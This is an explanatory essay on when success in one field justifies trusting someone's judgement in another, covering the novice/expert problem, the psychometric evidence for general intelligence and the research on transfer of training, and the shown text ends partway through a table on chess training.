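# General intelligence and trust across domains: when a record in one field justifies relying on someone's judgement in another

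## What do we assume when we trust an expert outside their field?

People who do well at one kind of mental work tend to do well at other kinds. This lends some support to the everyday habit of relying on accomplished people's judgement outside their own fields. Boards recruit retired generals, and newspapers ask Nobel laureates in chemistry about schools. Whether the habit is sound depends on what general intelligence is, how strongly ability in one field predicts ability in another, and whether anything a person learns in the first field is useful in the second. The same questions now arise about AI systems. Systems that do well on one test also tend to do well on others, but their abilities are uneven in ways that human abilities are not.

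A domain is a set of questions or tasks that call on the same body of knowledge and the same methods, such as physics, chess, plumbing or contract law. Here, F is the domain in which someone has a record of success, and D is the domain in which others want to know whether to trust them. If a journalist asks a celebrated physicist about economic policy, F is physics and D is economics. For example, Einstein (1949) began *Why Socialism?*, an essay for the first issue of *Monthly Review*, by asking whether someone who is no expert on economic and social issues should express views on socialism. He thought so, for several reasons.

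### The novice's problem

A newspaper reader who knows no economics cannot check the physicist's answer or that of an economist who disagrees. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, traces this difficulty to Plato's *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. Scientists evaluating a colleague can start by comparing the colleague's opinions on the subject with their own, but novices have no such opinions, or none they trust.

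Tyler Alterman, who designed hiring and selection procedures for organisations in the effective altruism movement, turned the difficulty into an argument that he calls the paradox of expertise assessment:

1. If you are not an expert in D, you cannot independently assess whether someone else is.
2. You are not an expert in D.
3. Therefore you cannot independently assess whether someone is an expert in D.

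Alterman rejects the first premise. He argues that there are domain-general markers of expertise, which an outsider can read without knowing the field. He proposes four: the person processes the relevant information in ways that novices do not, regularly deals with good sources of it, gets feedback that exposes their mistakes, and has spent enough time on all this. He offers these only as necessary conditions, so a person could meet all four and still not be an expert. *Evaluating expertise* suggests signs that depend more on results, such as predicting the future better than simple extrapolation, or fixing broken things better than the ordinary person.

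These checks are general because the same ones apply to a cardiologist and to a graphic designer, but each requires looking at what the candidate has done in D. A record in F is a much easier marker to use. A novice can read about a physicist's fame in the newspaper, for example, and rely on it without knowing anything about what the physicist has done in D.

*The Paradox of Expert Opinion* treats any visible measure of expertise as actual expertise plus an error. Choosing whoever scores highest therefore favours people with a lot of expertise, but also people whose scores greatly overstate it. Anyone who gains from a high score also has a reason to raise it without becoming more expert. The higher the score, the more an observer is likely to overestimate the person's expertise.

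Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, raises a more basic objection. Goldman had listed five kinds of evidence that a novice might use to judge experts: rival experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals and credentials, signs of bias, and track records. Levy accepts that people use all five and that all five distinguish good experts from bad ones, but he argues that using them well in a live dispute takes expertise. A polished performance in debate may come from a genuine expert or from a well-prepared industry advocate, and both sides of a long-running controversy can usually produce people with excellent credentials. On his account, novices use these criteria to extend the trust they already have to new people and new claims, and if that trust is misplaced, the criteria will not correct it. Trusting the physicist on economics extends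 trust in this way, to a subject far from the physics where it began.

### The argument from F to D

Spelled out, the reasoning behind that extension has four steps:

1. This person excels at F.
2. Ability correlates across domains.
3. So we should expect this person to perform above average at D.
4. So we should give their judgement on D extra weight.

Even step 1, which looks safe, assumes that the novice can assess the record in F. A track record is a set of past performances that someone can score against outcomes or an accepted standard. Goldman explains how a novice can do the scoring. Few people alive today could say, except by guessing, whether there will be an eclipse of the sun over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing in the street there that day will know. If someone repeatedly makes statements that others cannot assess at the time but later find to be right, that person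 must have some way of knowing that the others lack. Similarly, the owner of a broken air conditioner may not know how to fix it but can tell when it runs again. Luck is a poor explanation for success when there are very many possible answers, as when a doctor picks one medicine out of tens of thousands and the patient recovers.

Judging experts by their track records fails when outsiders can't tell whether the experts were right. Herrmann (2022), in *Prediction with expert advice applied to the problem of prediction*, imagines a novice who watches two mathematicians write out different answers to a problem she cannot solve. Unless a reliable computer can check the answers for her, she cannot establish a track record for either mathematician, however many answers she collects.

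Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, calls a domain obvious if ordinary adults can see success in it for themselves, as they can in axe-throwing or car repair, and subtle if they can't. Particle physics is probably subtle, but nuclear engineers depend on its results, and anyone can see whether a reactor works. So novices have indirect grounds for trusting particle physics as a field, and therefore for trusting how it ranks its own members. If a subtle domain has no such link to an obvious one, Nguyen calls it a cognitive island, where only experts can recognise experts. He thinks morality and aesthetics are likely candidates, and he mentions macroeconomics as a possible one.

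If he is right about macroeconomics, the physicist example has an awkward shape. The novice has decent grounds for believing that the physicist is good at physics and poor grounds for telling which economists are good at economics. The temptation to lean on the record in F is therefore greatest where it will be hardest to find out whether doing so was a mistake. (For the same reason, Alterman's first premise may be false of car repair and close to true of macroeconomics.)

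Levy distinguishes a record of successful predictions, which is what Goldman has in mind, from the more familiar record of publications, grants and prizes. A prize reflects other specialists' opinion of someone's work in F, but the public tends to treat it as evidence of more than that. In *Friedrich von Hayek*, the Nobel Prize website's text of his 1974 banquet speech, Hayek worried that the prize gives its winner an authority "which in economics no man ought to possess". He was talking about economists speaking on economics, and a physics prize is even weaker evidence of someone's judgement on that subject.

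### What has to carry over

Step 2 uses the term correlation, written *r*, which is a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together across a population. Height and weight are positively correlated among adults because taller people tend to be heavier. If *r* is 1, you can predict someone's exact position on one quantity from their position on the other. If it is 0, a high score on one gives no reason to expect a high or low score on the other. If it is negative, people who are high on one tend to be low on the other.

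Correlations describe populations, so even if skill in physics and skill in economics are positively correlated, many brilliant physicists can still be hopeless at economics. The correlation justifies only an expectation that a skilled physicist will be better than average at economics, and only when we know nothing else relevant about that person. The larger *r* is, the higher that expectation should be.

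It also matters why the abilities go together. People who call a talent "transferable" may mean any of three things, and each gives a different reason for listening to the physicist.

When we trust a physicist's judgement about economics, we may assume that the physicist has some general capacity, such as quickness in learning or in handling abstract problems, that helped in physics and would help with almost anything else. Psychologists study this possibility in their work on the general factor, the single dimension that best summarises people's scores across many mental tests. Such a capacity is an aptitude, so it gives us reason to expect that the physicist would learn economics faster than most people, but much less reason to expect that a physicist who has never studied economics knows anything about it now. A novice who relies on this capacity should therefore ask how long the physicist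 has spent on economics.

When we trust an expert outside their field, we may be assuming that a skill they learned in it also improves their judgement outside it. Physicists, for example, learn to build mathematical models, make rough estimates and work out how a system responds to a disturbance, and economists do some of the same things. If these shared techniques give a physicist an advantage in economics, it should be largest on questions where they apply and shrink as the questions get further from physics, which an advantage from a general trait would not do. The physicist might have a considerable advantage in working out how a formal model of prices behaves, but a negligible one in predicting whether a parliament will keep to a budget.

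We may be assuming that some people have better judgement whatever the subject, because they are better at weighing conflicting claims, noticing weak arguments and knowing when they are out of their depth. *The General Factor Of Correctness* (2015) applies this idea in a half-serious investment plan. For a long time, most archaeologists believed that the Clovis people were the first inhabitants of the Americas. The essay proposes finding economists who accepted back then that others had arrived earlier, and following their investment advice. The reasoning is that they picked out a true conclusion from a confused debate in anthropology, and the same ability ought to work on a confused debate about economic data.

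The proposal requires a record of reaching the right side of disputes where the evidence is mixed and the physicist has no special training. This differs from the record of solving hard problems in physics that made the physicist famous. Someone with sound judgement should also show restraint. Einstein did not assume that economics works like astronomy. He wrote that the two might appear to have no essential differences in method, but that economic laws are hard to discover because many factors affect what economists observe, and these are very hard to evaluate separately. A physicist who notices this gives the novice some evidence of judgement, but it is thin, because a person can recognise that a subject is difficult without being able to answer its questions.

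### Better than average, and better than the specialists

Suppose step 3 is true and the physicist would do better on questions of economic policy than the average adult. Step 4 still does not follow in the form people usually want. The average adult has never studied economics, so doing better than them is a low standard, and the journalist could have asked an economist instead.

Goldman defines an expert in a domain as someone who has an extensive fund of true beliefs about it and the skills to apply them successfully to new questions. Knowing more than most people is therefore not enough. Someone who avoids a few of the false beliefs that nearly everyone holds about a subject is still not an expert in it. *What do experts know* similarly points out that not all undergraduates who have taken a chemistry course are experts in chemistry. If one adult in a thousand is a trained economist,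 even someone who knows more economics than 99 per cent of the public could still know less than every economist in the country. Levy says that experts who rely on their own judgement to settle questions outside their domain are typically far less reliable than the specialists.

"Extra weight" can therefore mean two things. It can mean more weight than a stranger's opinion would get, and steps 1 to 3 do support that. Or it can mean that the physicist's opinion should move someone who has already heard from the economists, which is a harder condition to meet. Goldman's treatment of agreement among experts gives a way to state it. Let *H* be some claim about economic policy that the economists believe. The physicist's agreement adds to the case for *H* only if

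P(physicist believes *H* | economists believe *H*, and *H* is true) > P(physicist believes *H* | economists believe *H*, and *H* is false).

If the physicist would agree with the economists 60 per cent of the time whether or not they were right, the agreement is no evidence for *H*. If the physicist would agree 60 per cent of the time when the economists are right and 40 per cent when they are wrong, the agreement multiplies the odds on *H* by 1.5, so a novice who thought *H* 75 per cent likely should move to about 82 per cent. This requires the physicist to have some ability to catch the economists' mistakes, which beating the average adult on a test of economics does not establish.

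When the two sides disagree, the novice can weigh both views instead of picking one. In *Gregory Lewis and Oliver Habryka trusting experts*, Lewis recommends weighing up which classes of expert are more relevant and forming a view on that basis. Herrmann describes a way to calculate the weights. Each adviser gets a weight of *e*^(−*ηL*), where *L* is the adviser's total past error and *η* is a positive number that sets how heavily errors count, and the novice's forecast is the weighted average of the advisers' forecasts. If *η* is 0.5, an economist with a total error of 2 gets about 82 per cent of the weight, and a physicist with a total error of 5 gets the rest. If the economist puts the chance of a recession at 70 per cent and the physicist puts it at 20, the novice's forecast is about 61 per cent. Over a long run of forecasts, versions of this method do almost as well as the best adviser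 in the group, even if the novice doesn't know in advance who that is.

That formula uses errors in D, and a physicist who has never made an economic forecast has no record of errors to put into it. We can use the physicist's record in F to guess a starting weight. A bad guess would soon stop mattering over a long series of forecasts with known outcomes. But questions of economic policy often come up only once, and their results may be disputed for years, so we may never be able to update the starting weight.

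## Is general intelligence a real trait in people?

The argument from F to D depends on its second step, the claim that ability correlates across domains. Psychologists have been gathering evidence on this since 1904, when Charles Spearman published a study that drew mainly on children in two English schools. At one of them, a preparatory school that mainly trained boys for Harrow, he compared the boys' places in Classics, French, English and mathematics with their musical ability and with how small a difference in pitch they could hear. All 15 correlations were positive. Classics correlated with French at 0.83, and mathematics with music at 0.51. The lowest correlation, 0.40, was between music and pitch, so a boy's musical ability predicted his place in Classics better than it predicted how well he heard pitch.

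People's scores on different mental tests all correlate positively with one another, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. Spearman had pitch results for only 33 boys at that school, but later researchers have found the same pattern in larger and more varied groups. *A Demonstration of The Positive Manifold of Cognitive Test Inter-correlations* covers 217 adults in Ecuador, a useful check because most research on intelligence comes from rich Western countries. Each adult took 11 tests, and all 55 correlations between pairs of tests were positive and large.

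*If you are good at one intelligence task* (Erceg, Greenberg and Cobeta, 2024), a study for the website Clearer Thinking, used a much wider range of tasks, 62 in all. Of the 1,891 correlations between pairs of tasks, 1,847 (98 per cent) were positive, and the average across all pairs was 0.41. The 44 negative correlations averaged only 0.07 in size, and even the task most weakly related to the others had an average correlation of 0.18 with them. However, nobody took all 62 tasks, and most people took six or seven, chosen at random. Someone who takes seven has about a 1 in 90 chance of getting any particular pair, so each correlation is based on a small part of the sample, and chance could easily account for some of the negative ones.

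There were exceptions even in Spearman's preparatory school, where he noted that the best musician was far from the top intellectually.

### How factor analysis extracts g

Factor analysis, which Spearman pioneered, summarises a table of correlations with a small number of dimensions. Here is a made-up example, in which a large group of adults takes four tests:

| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Pattern puzzles | Digit recall |
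|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Arithmetic | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Pattern puzzles | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Digit recall | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 1 |

Vocabulary has the highest correlations with the other tests, and digit recall has the lowest. The pattern is also very regular. Vocabulary has a correlation of 0.48 with pattern puzzles, and arithmetic has one of 0.42, a ratio of 8 to 7. Their correlations with digit recall, 0.40 and 0.35, are in the same ratio. Spearman found a rougher version of this regularity among his schoolboys.

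A single dimension can account for a table like this. Give each test a loading, which is its correlation with the general factor, and suppose that the tests have nothing else in common. The correlation between any two tests then equals the product of their loadings. Solving for vocabulary gives

loading² = (0.56 × 0.48) / 0.42 = 0.64,

so its loading is 0.8. The same calculation gives 0.7 for arithmetic, 0.6 for pattern puzzles and 0.5 for digit recall, and these four numbers reproduce all six correlations. For example, pattern puzzles and digit recall should correlate at 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, and they do. Real data never fit this neatly, so researchers use software to find the loadings that come closest.

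These loadings describe the general factor, or *g*. Squaring a test's loading gives the share of people's differences on that test that goes with *g*, which is 64 per cent for vocabulary, 25 per cent for digit recall and about 44 per cent on average across the four tests. Many researchers use a related method, principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variation between people, called the first component. In this example it would capture about 57 per cent, more than the average for *g*, because it also counts some of what is peculiar to each test. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, puts the usual share for the first component of human test batteries at 40 to 60 per cent. Erceg and colleagues found 45 per cent.

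The general factor, *g*, doesn't depend much on how it is extracted or which tests are used. Johnson (2004) describes work by Ree and Earles, who extracted *g* from the same tests in several ways and found that people's scores on the different versions correlated at between 0.930 and 0.999. According to Krakauer, general factors from separately constructed test batteries correlate at more than 0.95.

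*g* leaves roughly half the variation between people unexplained, and some of the remainder follows a pattern. Spearman at first thought that abilities specific to one kind of work were negligible, but he found an exception when he compared two Latin exercises with two French ones. He calculated that what the Latin exercises shared overlapped by only 74 per cent with what the French ones shared. Later researchers found many clusters of related abilities. John Carroll, who surveyed a large number of factor analyses in 1993, arranged abilities in a hierarchy. *g* is at the top, broad abilities such as fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems) and crystallised knowledge (what a person has learned) are in the middle, and narrow abilities are at the bottom.

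Bryan (2020) explains that this middle level is worth having because broad abilities correlate moderately. At a correlation of about 0.95, they would hardly be distinct, and at about 0.05, there would be little reason to speak of general intelligence. The psychologist Howard Gardner proposed a larger number of separate intelligences, including musical and interpersonal ones, but *The shared variance amongst the measures of individual differences and trait EI* describes the evidence for his theory as scant.

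The hierarchy matters to the argument from F to D because two fields can share a broad ability as well as *g*. Physics and economics both involve a lot of quantitative reasoning, so a good physicist's advantage should be greater in economics than in diplomacy.

### One underlying cause

Few psychologists now dispute that scores on different mental tests correlate. Burgoyne et al. (2022) say the critical question is why. Krakauer distinguishes psychometric *g*, the statistical regularity, from psychological *g*, a single capacity in the mind or brain that would explain it. Psychometric *g* certainly exists, so whether general intelligence is a real trait depends on whether psychological *g* also exists.

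Spearman thought general intelligence, or *g*, was a real trait. According to Science News' *Essence of g*, he believed it reflected a kind of "mental energy". The psychologist Arthur Jensen later suggested that it reflected processing speed or the efficiency of the nervous system. In *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017) use thermometers to explain the idea. If you carry a set of cheap thermometers from place to place, their readings will rise and fall together, and factor analysis will find one factor, temperature, which is a real physical quantity that causes all the readings. If *g* is like temperature, we would expect different test batteries to yield almost the same *g*, as they do.

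Spearman also argued from measurement error. Among the village children, ratings of intelligence correlated with tests of hearing, sight and touch at only 0.38 on average. His measures were noisy, though, with the ratings correlating with one another at 0.55 and the sensory tests at 0.25. To correct for this, he divided 0.38 by √(0.55 × 0.25) and got about 1, which would mean that intelligence and sensory discrimination had the same thing at their core. To check the method, he had a man and a woman shoot at the same series of numbered bands on a target. Their hits correlated at 0.52, and the correction raised this to 1.00, as it should have. But with only 24 children, the correction is fragile. If the sensory tests had correlated with one another at 0.35 instead of 0.25, the corrected correlation would have been 0.87.

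If *g* alone explains why abilities are correlated, they shouldn't influence one another directly. Anything that raises *g* should also raise every test score, especially on the tests with the highest loadings. Schooling is an obvious candidate, but it seems to change something other than *g*. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span*, a review, concludes that if *g* is a trait that causes differences in many abilities, the current evidence is against education acting directly on it. This doesn't rule out such a trait, since *g* could be real but hard to change.

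Evidence on how children develop is harder to reconcile with a single cause. If one capacity drives every ability, a child who makes unusual progress in reasoning should tend to make unusual progress in memory too. *Beyond Structure and Change* (Demetriou, Spanoudis and colleagues, 2026) reports on 313 children in Nicosia who were tested three times, a year apart, on attention, working memory and two kinds of reasoning. Each time, the children's scores had a clear general factor, and their positions on it were fairly stable, correlating at 0.71 over two years. But their gains, relative to what their age and starting scores predicted, hardly correlated across abilities, averaging 0.03 in the first year and −0.04 in the second. Gains are noisier than scores because they include the errors of two tests, so the true correlations may well be higher. Even so, they are very unlikely to be nearly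 as strong as we would expect if a single capacity were growing.

### Many small parts

Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that tests could correlate without a single ability underlying them all. Suppose the mind has 100 small components, people's strengths in them are independent, and each test draws on a random selection. Two tests that each use 50 components will share about 25, so their scores will correlate at about 25/50 = 0.5. More generally, the expected correlation is the number of shared components divided by the square root of the product of the numbers each test uses.

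This can produce the made-up table above. Let vocabulary use 64 components, arithmetic 49, pattern puzzles 36 and digit recall 25. Vocabulary and arithmetic will share about 31 components, which gives a correlation of 31.36/√(64 × 49) = 0.56, as in the table. The other five correlations also match. A factor analyst would find one general factor with the same four loadings, although no component was designed to affect all the tests. On this account, a high loading means only that a test uses many of the mind's components.

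Any test that psychologists can devise requires people to do several things at once. A written vocabulary test, for example, requires reading and attention as well as knowledge of words. It is therefore plausible that scores on different tests correlate because the tests draw on some of the same abilities. Van der Maas and colleagues think this overlap must account for at least some of the correlation.

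Van der Maas and colleagues report several objections from Jensen and Hans Eysenck. Complex tests should have higher loadings than narrow ones, but some very narrow tests also have high loadings. Repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards seem to require much the same processes, yet they often correlate only modestly, while some tests that look unrelated correlate highly. And brain damage can impair one ability and spare others, although with so much overlap it might be expected to cause more general impairment. Van der Maas and colleagues doubt how robust these findings are. Spearman's own results offer some support for the point about narrow tests. He estimated that the ability to hear differences in pitch correlated with general intelligence at 0.94, but that estimate comes from a few dozen boys and depends on a correction for error.

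Process overlap theory, which Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed in 2016, is a more specific version of Thomson's idea. Its components include executive processes, such as controlling attention and keeping a goal in mind, which many different tasks require, and specialised processes, which only one kind of task requires. Tests from different areas correlate because they use some of the same executive processes, and tests from the same area correlate more strongly because they also share specialised ones. This would explain why broad abilities form clusters. It also implies that the tests that rely most on attention and working memory should have the highest loadings. Kovacs and Conway argue that their theory can predict particular patterns of correlation, which would answer one complaint against Thomson.

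The Ecuadorian results fit this less well. Tests of word knowledge, such as pronouncing words correctly, had particularly high loadings on *g* there, and pronouncing a familiar word doesn't appear to need much executive control. *A Demonstration of The Positive Manifold of Cognitive Test Inter-correlations* suggests that knowledge of words and concepts helps to direct thinking in many areas. Alternatively, people with better executive control may have learned more words as they grew up. In that case, the correlation depends on a person's history as well as on what they do during the test.

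### Abilities that help each other grow

Mutualism, a theory that Han van der Maas and others proposed in 2006, holds that mental abilities correlate mainly because they help each other grow. A child with a large vocabulary finds it easier to follow explanations and so learns to reason better, and a child who reasons well can work out the meaning of more words. In this theory, abilities that were unrelated at first come to correlate even though they have no common cause.

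The model comes from ecology, where it describes populations of species that benefit one another. For an ability *x*ᵢ, growth over time is

d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *a*ᵢ*x*ᵢ(1 − *x*ᵢ/*K*ᵢ) + *a*ᵢ Σⱼ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ/*K*ᵢ.

The first part describes an ability growing by itself at rate *a*ᵢ until it reaches a limit, *K*ᵢ, which depends on the person's genes and environment. The second part adds the effect of every other ability, where *M*ᵢⱼ is how strongly ability *j* boosts ability *i*. Growth stops when the ability's level, *x*ᵢ, equals *K*ᵢ + Σⱼ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ, which is its own limit plus the contributions from the other abilities.

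If two abilities have independent limits that vary equally from person to person, and each helps the other with strength *c*, their final levels will correlate at 2*c*/(1 + *c*²). When *c* is 0.2, the correlation is about 0.38, which is close to the average that Erceg and colleagues found. With more abilities, weaker links can produce the same correlation, and some of them can be negative.

Van der Maas and colleagues note that if all the links between abilities are equally strong, mutualism implies exactly the same correlations as a single general factor with equal loadings. Testing people once therefore can't distinguish the two. Researchers have to follow people over time and see whether being good at one thing leads to faster growth in another.

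Kievit, Lindenberger and colleagues (2017), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence*, tested 785 people aged 14 to 25 and retested 566 of them about a year and a half later. People who began with better vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and people who began with better reasoning gained more in vocabulary. The researchers compared three models. One had a general factor and no direct links between the two abilities, another had a link from reasoning to vocabulary only, and the mutualism model had links in both directions. The mutualism model fitted much better, even after a penalty for its greater complexity. Kievit, Hofman and Nation (2019), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children*, got the same result with 227 children aged six to eight.

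Such findings can be misleading for a statistical reason. Two teenagers might get the same score on a reasoning test, though one has a much better vocabulary. If vocabulary and reasoning generally go together, that teenager is more likely than the other to have had a bad day on the reasoning test. Their score will probably rise next time, and it will look as if their vocabulary had improved their reasoning.

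Sorjonen, Melin and Melin (2026), in *Inconclusive mutually reinforcing effects between associative learning and fluid intelligence*, argue that errors like this may account for much of the evidence. They examined a recent study of 160 Chinese schoolchildren, which had reported that learning ability and reasoning strengthened each other. They didn't have the original data, so they simulated data with the same correlations and fitted five models. Only the type of model used in the original study gave a positive effect. Two models that ran time backwards, in which a real effect should have changed sign, implied the opposite conclusion, and another showed no effect. The fifth included no direct effects between the abilities and still fitted the data very well. The team had earlier made a similar criticism of the 2017 study of vocabulary and reasoning. Their analysis shows that the evidence is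 weaker than it looks, but it doesn't show that abilities fail to help each other.

The data from the children in Nicosia also give mutualism little support. Demetriou and colleagues tested whether each ability in one year predicted the others in the next, and none of the 24 links remained after they corrected for the number of comparisons. The best predictor of a child's later score in an ability was their earlier score in it. However, a sample of that size could have missed very weak links, and mutualism requires only weak ones.

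The explanations are compatible, and van der Maas and colleagues combine them in one model, in which abilities help each other grow, tests overlap, and a few processes such as working memory have more influence than the rest. A combined model like this seems more likely than any one explanation alone. *g* would then be a real fact about how people differ, but not a single thing inside each person.

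### Predicting is easier than training

A novice deciding whether to listen to the physicist doesn't need to settle this question. If arithmetic and vocabulary correlate at 0.56, someone with a high arithmetic score will probably have an above-average vocabulary, whether the correlation comes from a common cause, overlapping components or abilities strengthening each other over years. Van der Maas and colleagues compare this kind of *g* to an economic index, which summarises the state of an economy without causing it but is still useful for forecasting.

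The effects of training, however, depend on which explanation is right. If *g* is a common cause, raising it by one standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's scores are spread) would raise vocabulary by 0.8 of a standard deviation and digit recall by 0.5, given the loadings in the made-up table. If the correlations come from overlapping components, there is no *g* to train. Practising arithmetic will improve vocabulary only if it strengthens components that both tests use, and it might strengthen only components that the vocabulary test doesn't use. Under mutualism, some of the benefit spreads, but not much. In the example with *c* at 0.2, raising the limit of one ability by 10 points eventually raises the other by about 2.

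Demetriou and colleagues also had 155 children aged five to seven practise three attention tasks over 30 sessions, about two weeks apart. Many tasks probably depend on controlling attention, so training it might have general effects if any training does. The researchers ran 64 analyses of whether changes during the training carried over to abilities the children hadn't practised, and found no reliable effect. The study had no comparison group, so we can't even be sure that the training caused the improvements in attention.

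In the same research, a child's *g* was a good guide to their *g* a year or two later. But in three groups of children, it correlated at only 0.05 to 0.12 with how much they improved relative to their age and starting point. This is a reason not to treat a high *g* as a general ability to improve, though it doesn't show how fast an adult with a high *g* would learn a new subject.

Prediction requires the correlation between abilities to be stable and to hold for the kind of person in question. Average scores on intelligence tests rose for much of the twentieth century, a trend known as the Flynn effect, and some researchers suspect that abilities became more specialised as scores rose. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* reports that correlations between six subtests in Austria declined from 2005 to 2018, although the change was not statistically significant. *Generational IQ test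 score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence*, a study of Austrian Air Force pilots and air traffic controllers, found no weakening between 1992 and 2016, even though scores rose on 11 of 12 subtests. The pilots and controllers were highly selected, however, and correlations may behave differently at the top of the range. Neither study suggests that the positive manifold is about to disappear.

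A bigger problem for the physicist is specialisation over a lifetime. Spearman knew that results from Columbia University showed smaller correlations between subjects than he had found in schools. He thought a university was the wrong place to look, because students choose the subjects that suit their purposes and put their effort into those, whereas the pupils in his schools all took every subject on roughly equal terms. A professional physicist has concentrated on one subject for decades, so correlations between test scores probably overstate how closely an adult's performance in physics matches their performance in economics.

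### Is human intelligence specialised?

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, deny that human intelligence is general in any meaningful way. They are writing about what AI researchers should aim for, and they object to using people as the model of a general intelligence. They argue that evolution shaped humans for the tasks that mattered to survival in the physical world. People find walking across a room easier than playing chess, but the reverse is true for computers. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but ordinary computer programs play far better. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that he is good at chess only compared with other humans, who are bad at it. In their view, people think of themselves as general because they can't see what they are unable to do.

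Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to act intelligently in every possible environment. They say human brains are general in the sense that, with enough time, memory and data, they could learn anything a computer can compute. Goldfeder and colleagues doubt this, and reply that even if it were true, real people have limited time, memory and attention and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

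They are probably right about the fraction, but that isn't evidence against *g*, because their argument is about breadth, meaning how many kinds of task humans can do well. Krakauer points out that in psychology "general intelligence" refers to correlations between abilities and not simply to how many there are. A species with only four abilities might still have a perfect general factor, if whoever was best at one was always best at the other three. Another might be capable of thousands of things and have no general factor, because being good at one made no difference to the chance of being good at another. Comparing humans with chess programs lowers our opinion of every human player by the same amount, so it doesn't change their order or any correlation between chess and other abilities.

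There is also direct evidence that evolved specialisation and a general factor can exist together. In Scientific American's *Is General Intelligence Compatible with Evolutionary Psychology?*, the psychologist Scott Barry Kaufman describes a puzzle in which people choose which cards to turn over to check a rule. Only 10 to 20 per cent get it right when the rule is about letters and numbers, but more than 75 per cent do when it describes a realistic situation. Some evolutionary psychologists take this as evidence that the mind has specialised mechanisms for problems our ancestors faced, such as spotting cheats and avoiding danger. Kaufman and his colleagues gave people 70 of these problems, some with arbitrary rules, some about social exchange and some about physical danger. People did much better on the social and danger problems, as the evolutionary account predicts. Those with higher *g*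 were also more accurate on all three kinds.

Inferring someone's ability in one field from their record in another requires only that the two abilities be correlated across people, because the inference compares people with each other. The limited breadth of human intelligence becomes a problem when the new field is one that no human does well. A physicist could then be much better at it than most people, and even better than some specialists, and still be wrong most of the time.

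## Do skills learned in one domain carry over to another?

A physicist who comments on economics has decades of training in physics as well as general ability, and a novice might hope that this training has improved their judgement of economic policy. Psychologists use the term "transfer" for the effect of learning one thing on performance at another. Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, distinguish near transfer, between closely related domains, from far transfer, between loosely related ones. Transfer is near when studying algebra improves someone's geometry, and far when it improves their Chinese. There are many degrees between the two, and physics and economics are closely related in some areas but not in others.

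### Shared elements

In 1900, many teachers defended Latin and geometry by saying they strengthened the mind in general. If they were right, practice at one task should improve any other that uses the same faculty, such as attention or observation. Thorndike and Woodworth tested this in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function* (1901). They measured how well people did one task, trained them on a similar one until they had improved considerably, and then measured the first again. In one experiment, people guessed the areas of rectangles and found out the true area after each guess. After one or two thousand guesses they were much better at it, but their guesses about other shapes had generally improved less, and some people's had not improved at all.

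The skill could even differ between areas of almost the same size. One person's typical error was 6.2 square centimetres for areas of 41 square centimetres, but only 3.1 for areas of 42. That gap alone could easily be luck, since the person made only ten guesses at each size. But Thorndike and Woodworth calculated the odds for six sets of guesses, and four had too many large gaps for luck to be a believable explanation.

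Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice at one task improves performance at another only where the two have identical elements. Someone who has learned that they tend to guess too low can add a little to their guesses about triangles as well as rectangles. Someone who knows what a rectangle of 49 square centimetres looks like can compare a circle with it. On this theory, there is no general power of observation for practice to strengthen, and a physicist's training will help with economics only where the two subjects share techniques.

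### What chess masters learn

How much of an expert's skill applies outside the field depends on what the expert has learned. Psychologists have studied this most closely in chess. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that masters considered about as many moves as weaker players and looked about as far ahead, but remembered more of the position after a glance at the board.

In *Perception in Chess* (1973), Chase and Simon tested a master, a good amateur and a beginner. Each looked for five seconds at positions from the middle of real games, with 24 to 26 pieces on the board, and then rebuilt them from memory. The master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When Chase and Simon put the pieces on random squares, the master did no better than the other two, and all three did worse than the beginner had done on real positions.

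Chase and Simon proposed that masters see familiar groups of pieces, which they called chunks. If the master had simply had a better memory, the advantage should have remained when the pieces were shuffled. People can hold only about five items in mind at once, but five groups of four or five pieces add up to 20 pieces or more. Remembering particular games doesn't seem to matter much. In a further test, the master recognised four of nine positions within a second, yet recalled them hardly better than the others (83 per cent of the pieces against 79).

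Three players is a very small sample, and later research has corrected one of the results. Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, combined 28 samples, with 903 people, from games, music, programming, sport and other fields. Experts did remember random material somewhat better than novices. The correlation between expertise and recall was 0.41, or 0.29 after an adjustment for studies that had probably gone unpublished. Chunks can also explain this, because a few familiar patterns appear by chance in any shuffled position, and experts know more patterns.

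According to *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017), a strong chess player knows tens of thousands of chunks, or familiar patterns of pieces, which are no use outside chess. If a physicist's expertise is similar, they are quick and confident in physics largely because they have seen most kinds of problem before. In economics they would have to work slowly, like any other newcomer, though they might not notice their lack of experience.

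### Training in chess, music and memory

Chess could still help indirectly, by strengthening the concentration and reasoning it requires for use elsewhere. Sala and Gobet report that chess players score about half a standard deviation higher than other people on cognitive tests, but this could be because clever people are more likely to take up chess and keep at it. To find out whether chess makes people cleverer, researchers have to teach it to some people and compare them with others.

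Sala and Gobet pooled experiments of this kind with children and young adolescents. The table shows the effects, in standard deviations, on abilities or school subjects that the training didn't cover. An effect of 0.34 is equivalent to about five IQ points.

| Training | All studies | Passive control groups | Active control groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.34 | not given separately | 0.10 (one study) |
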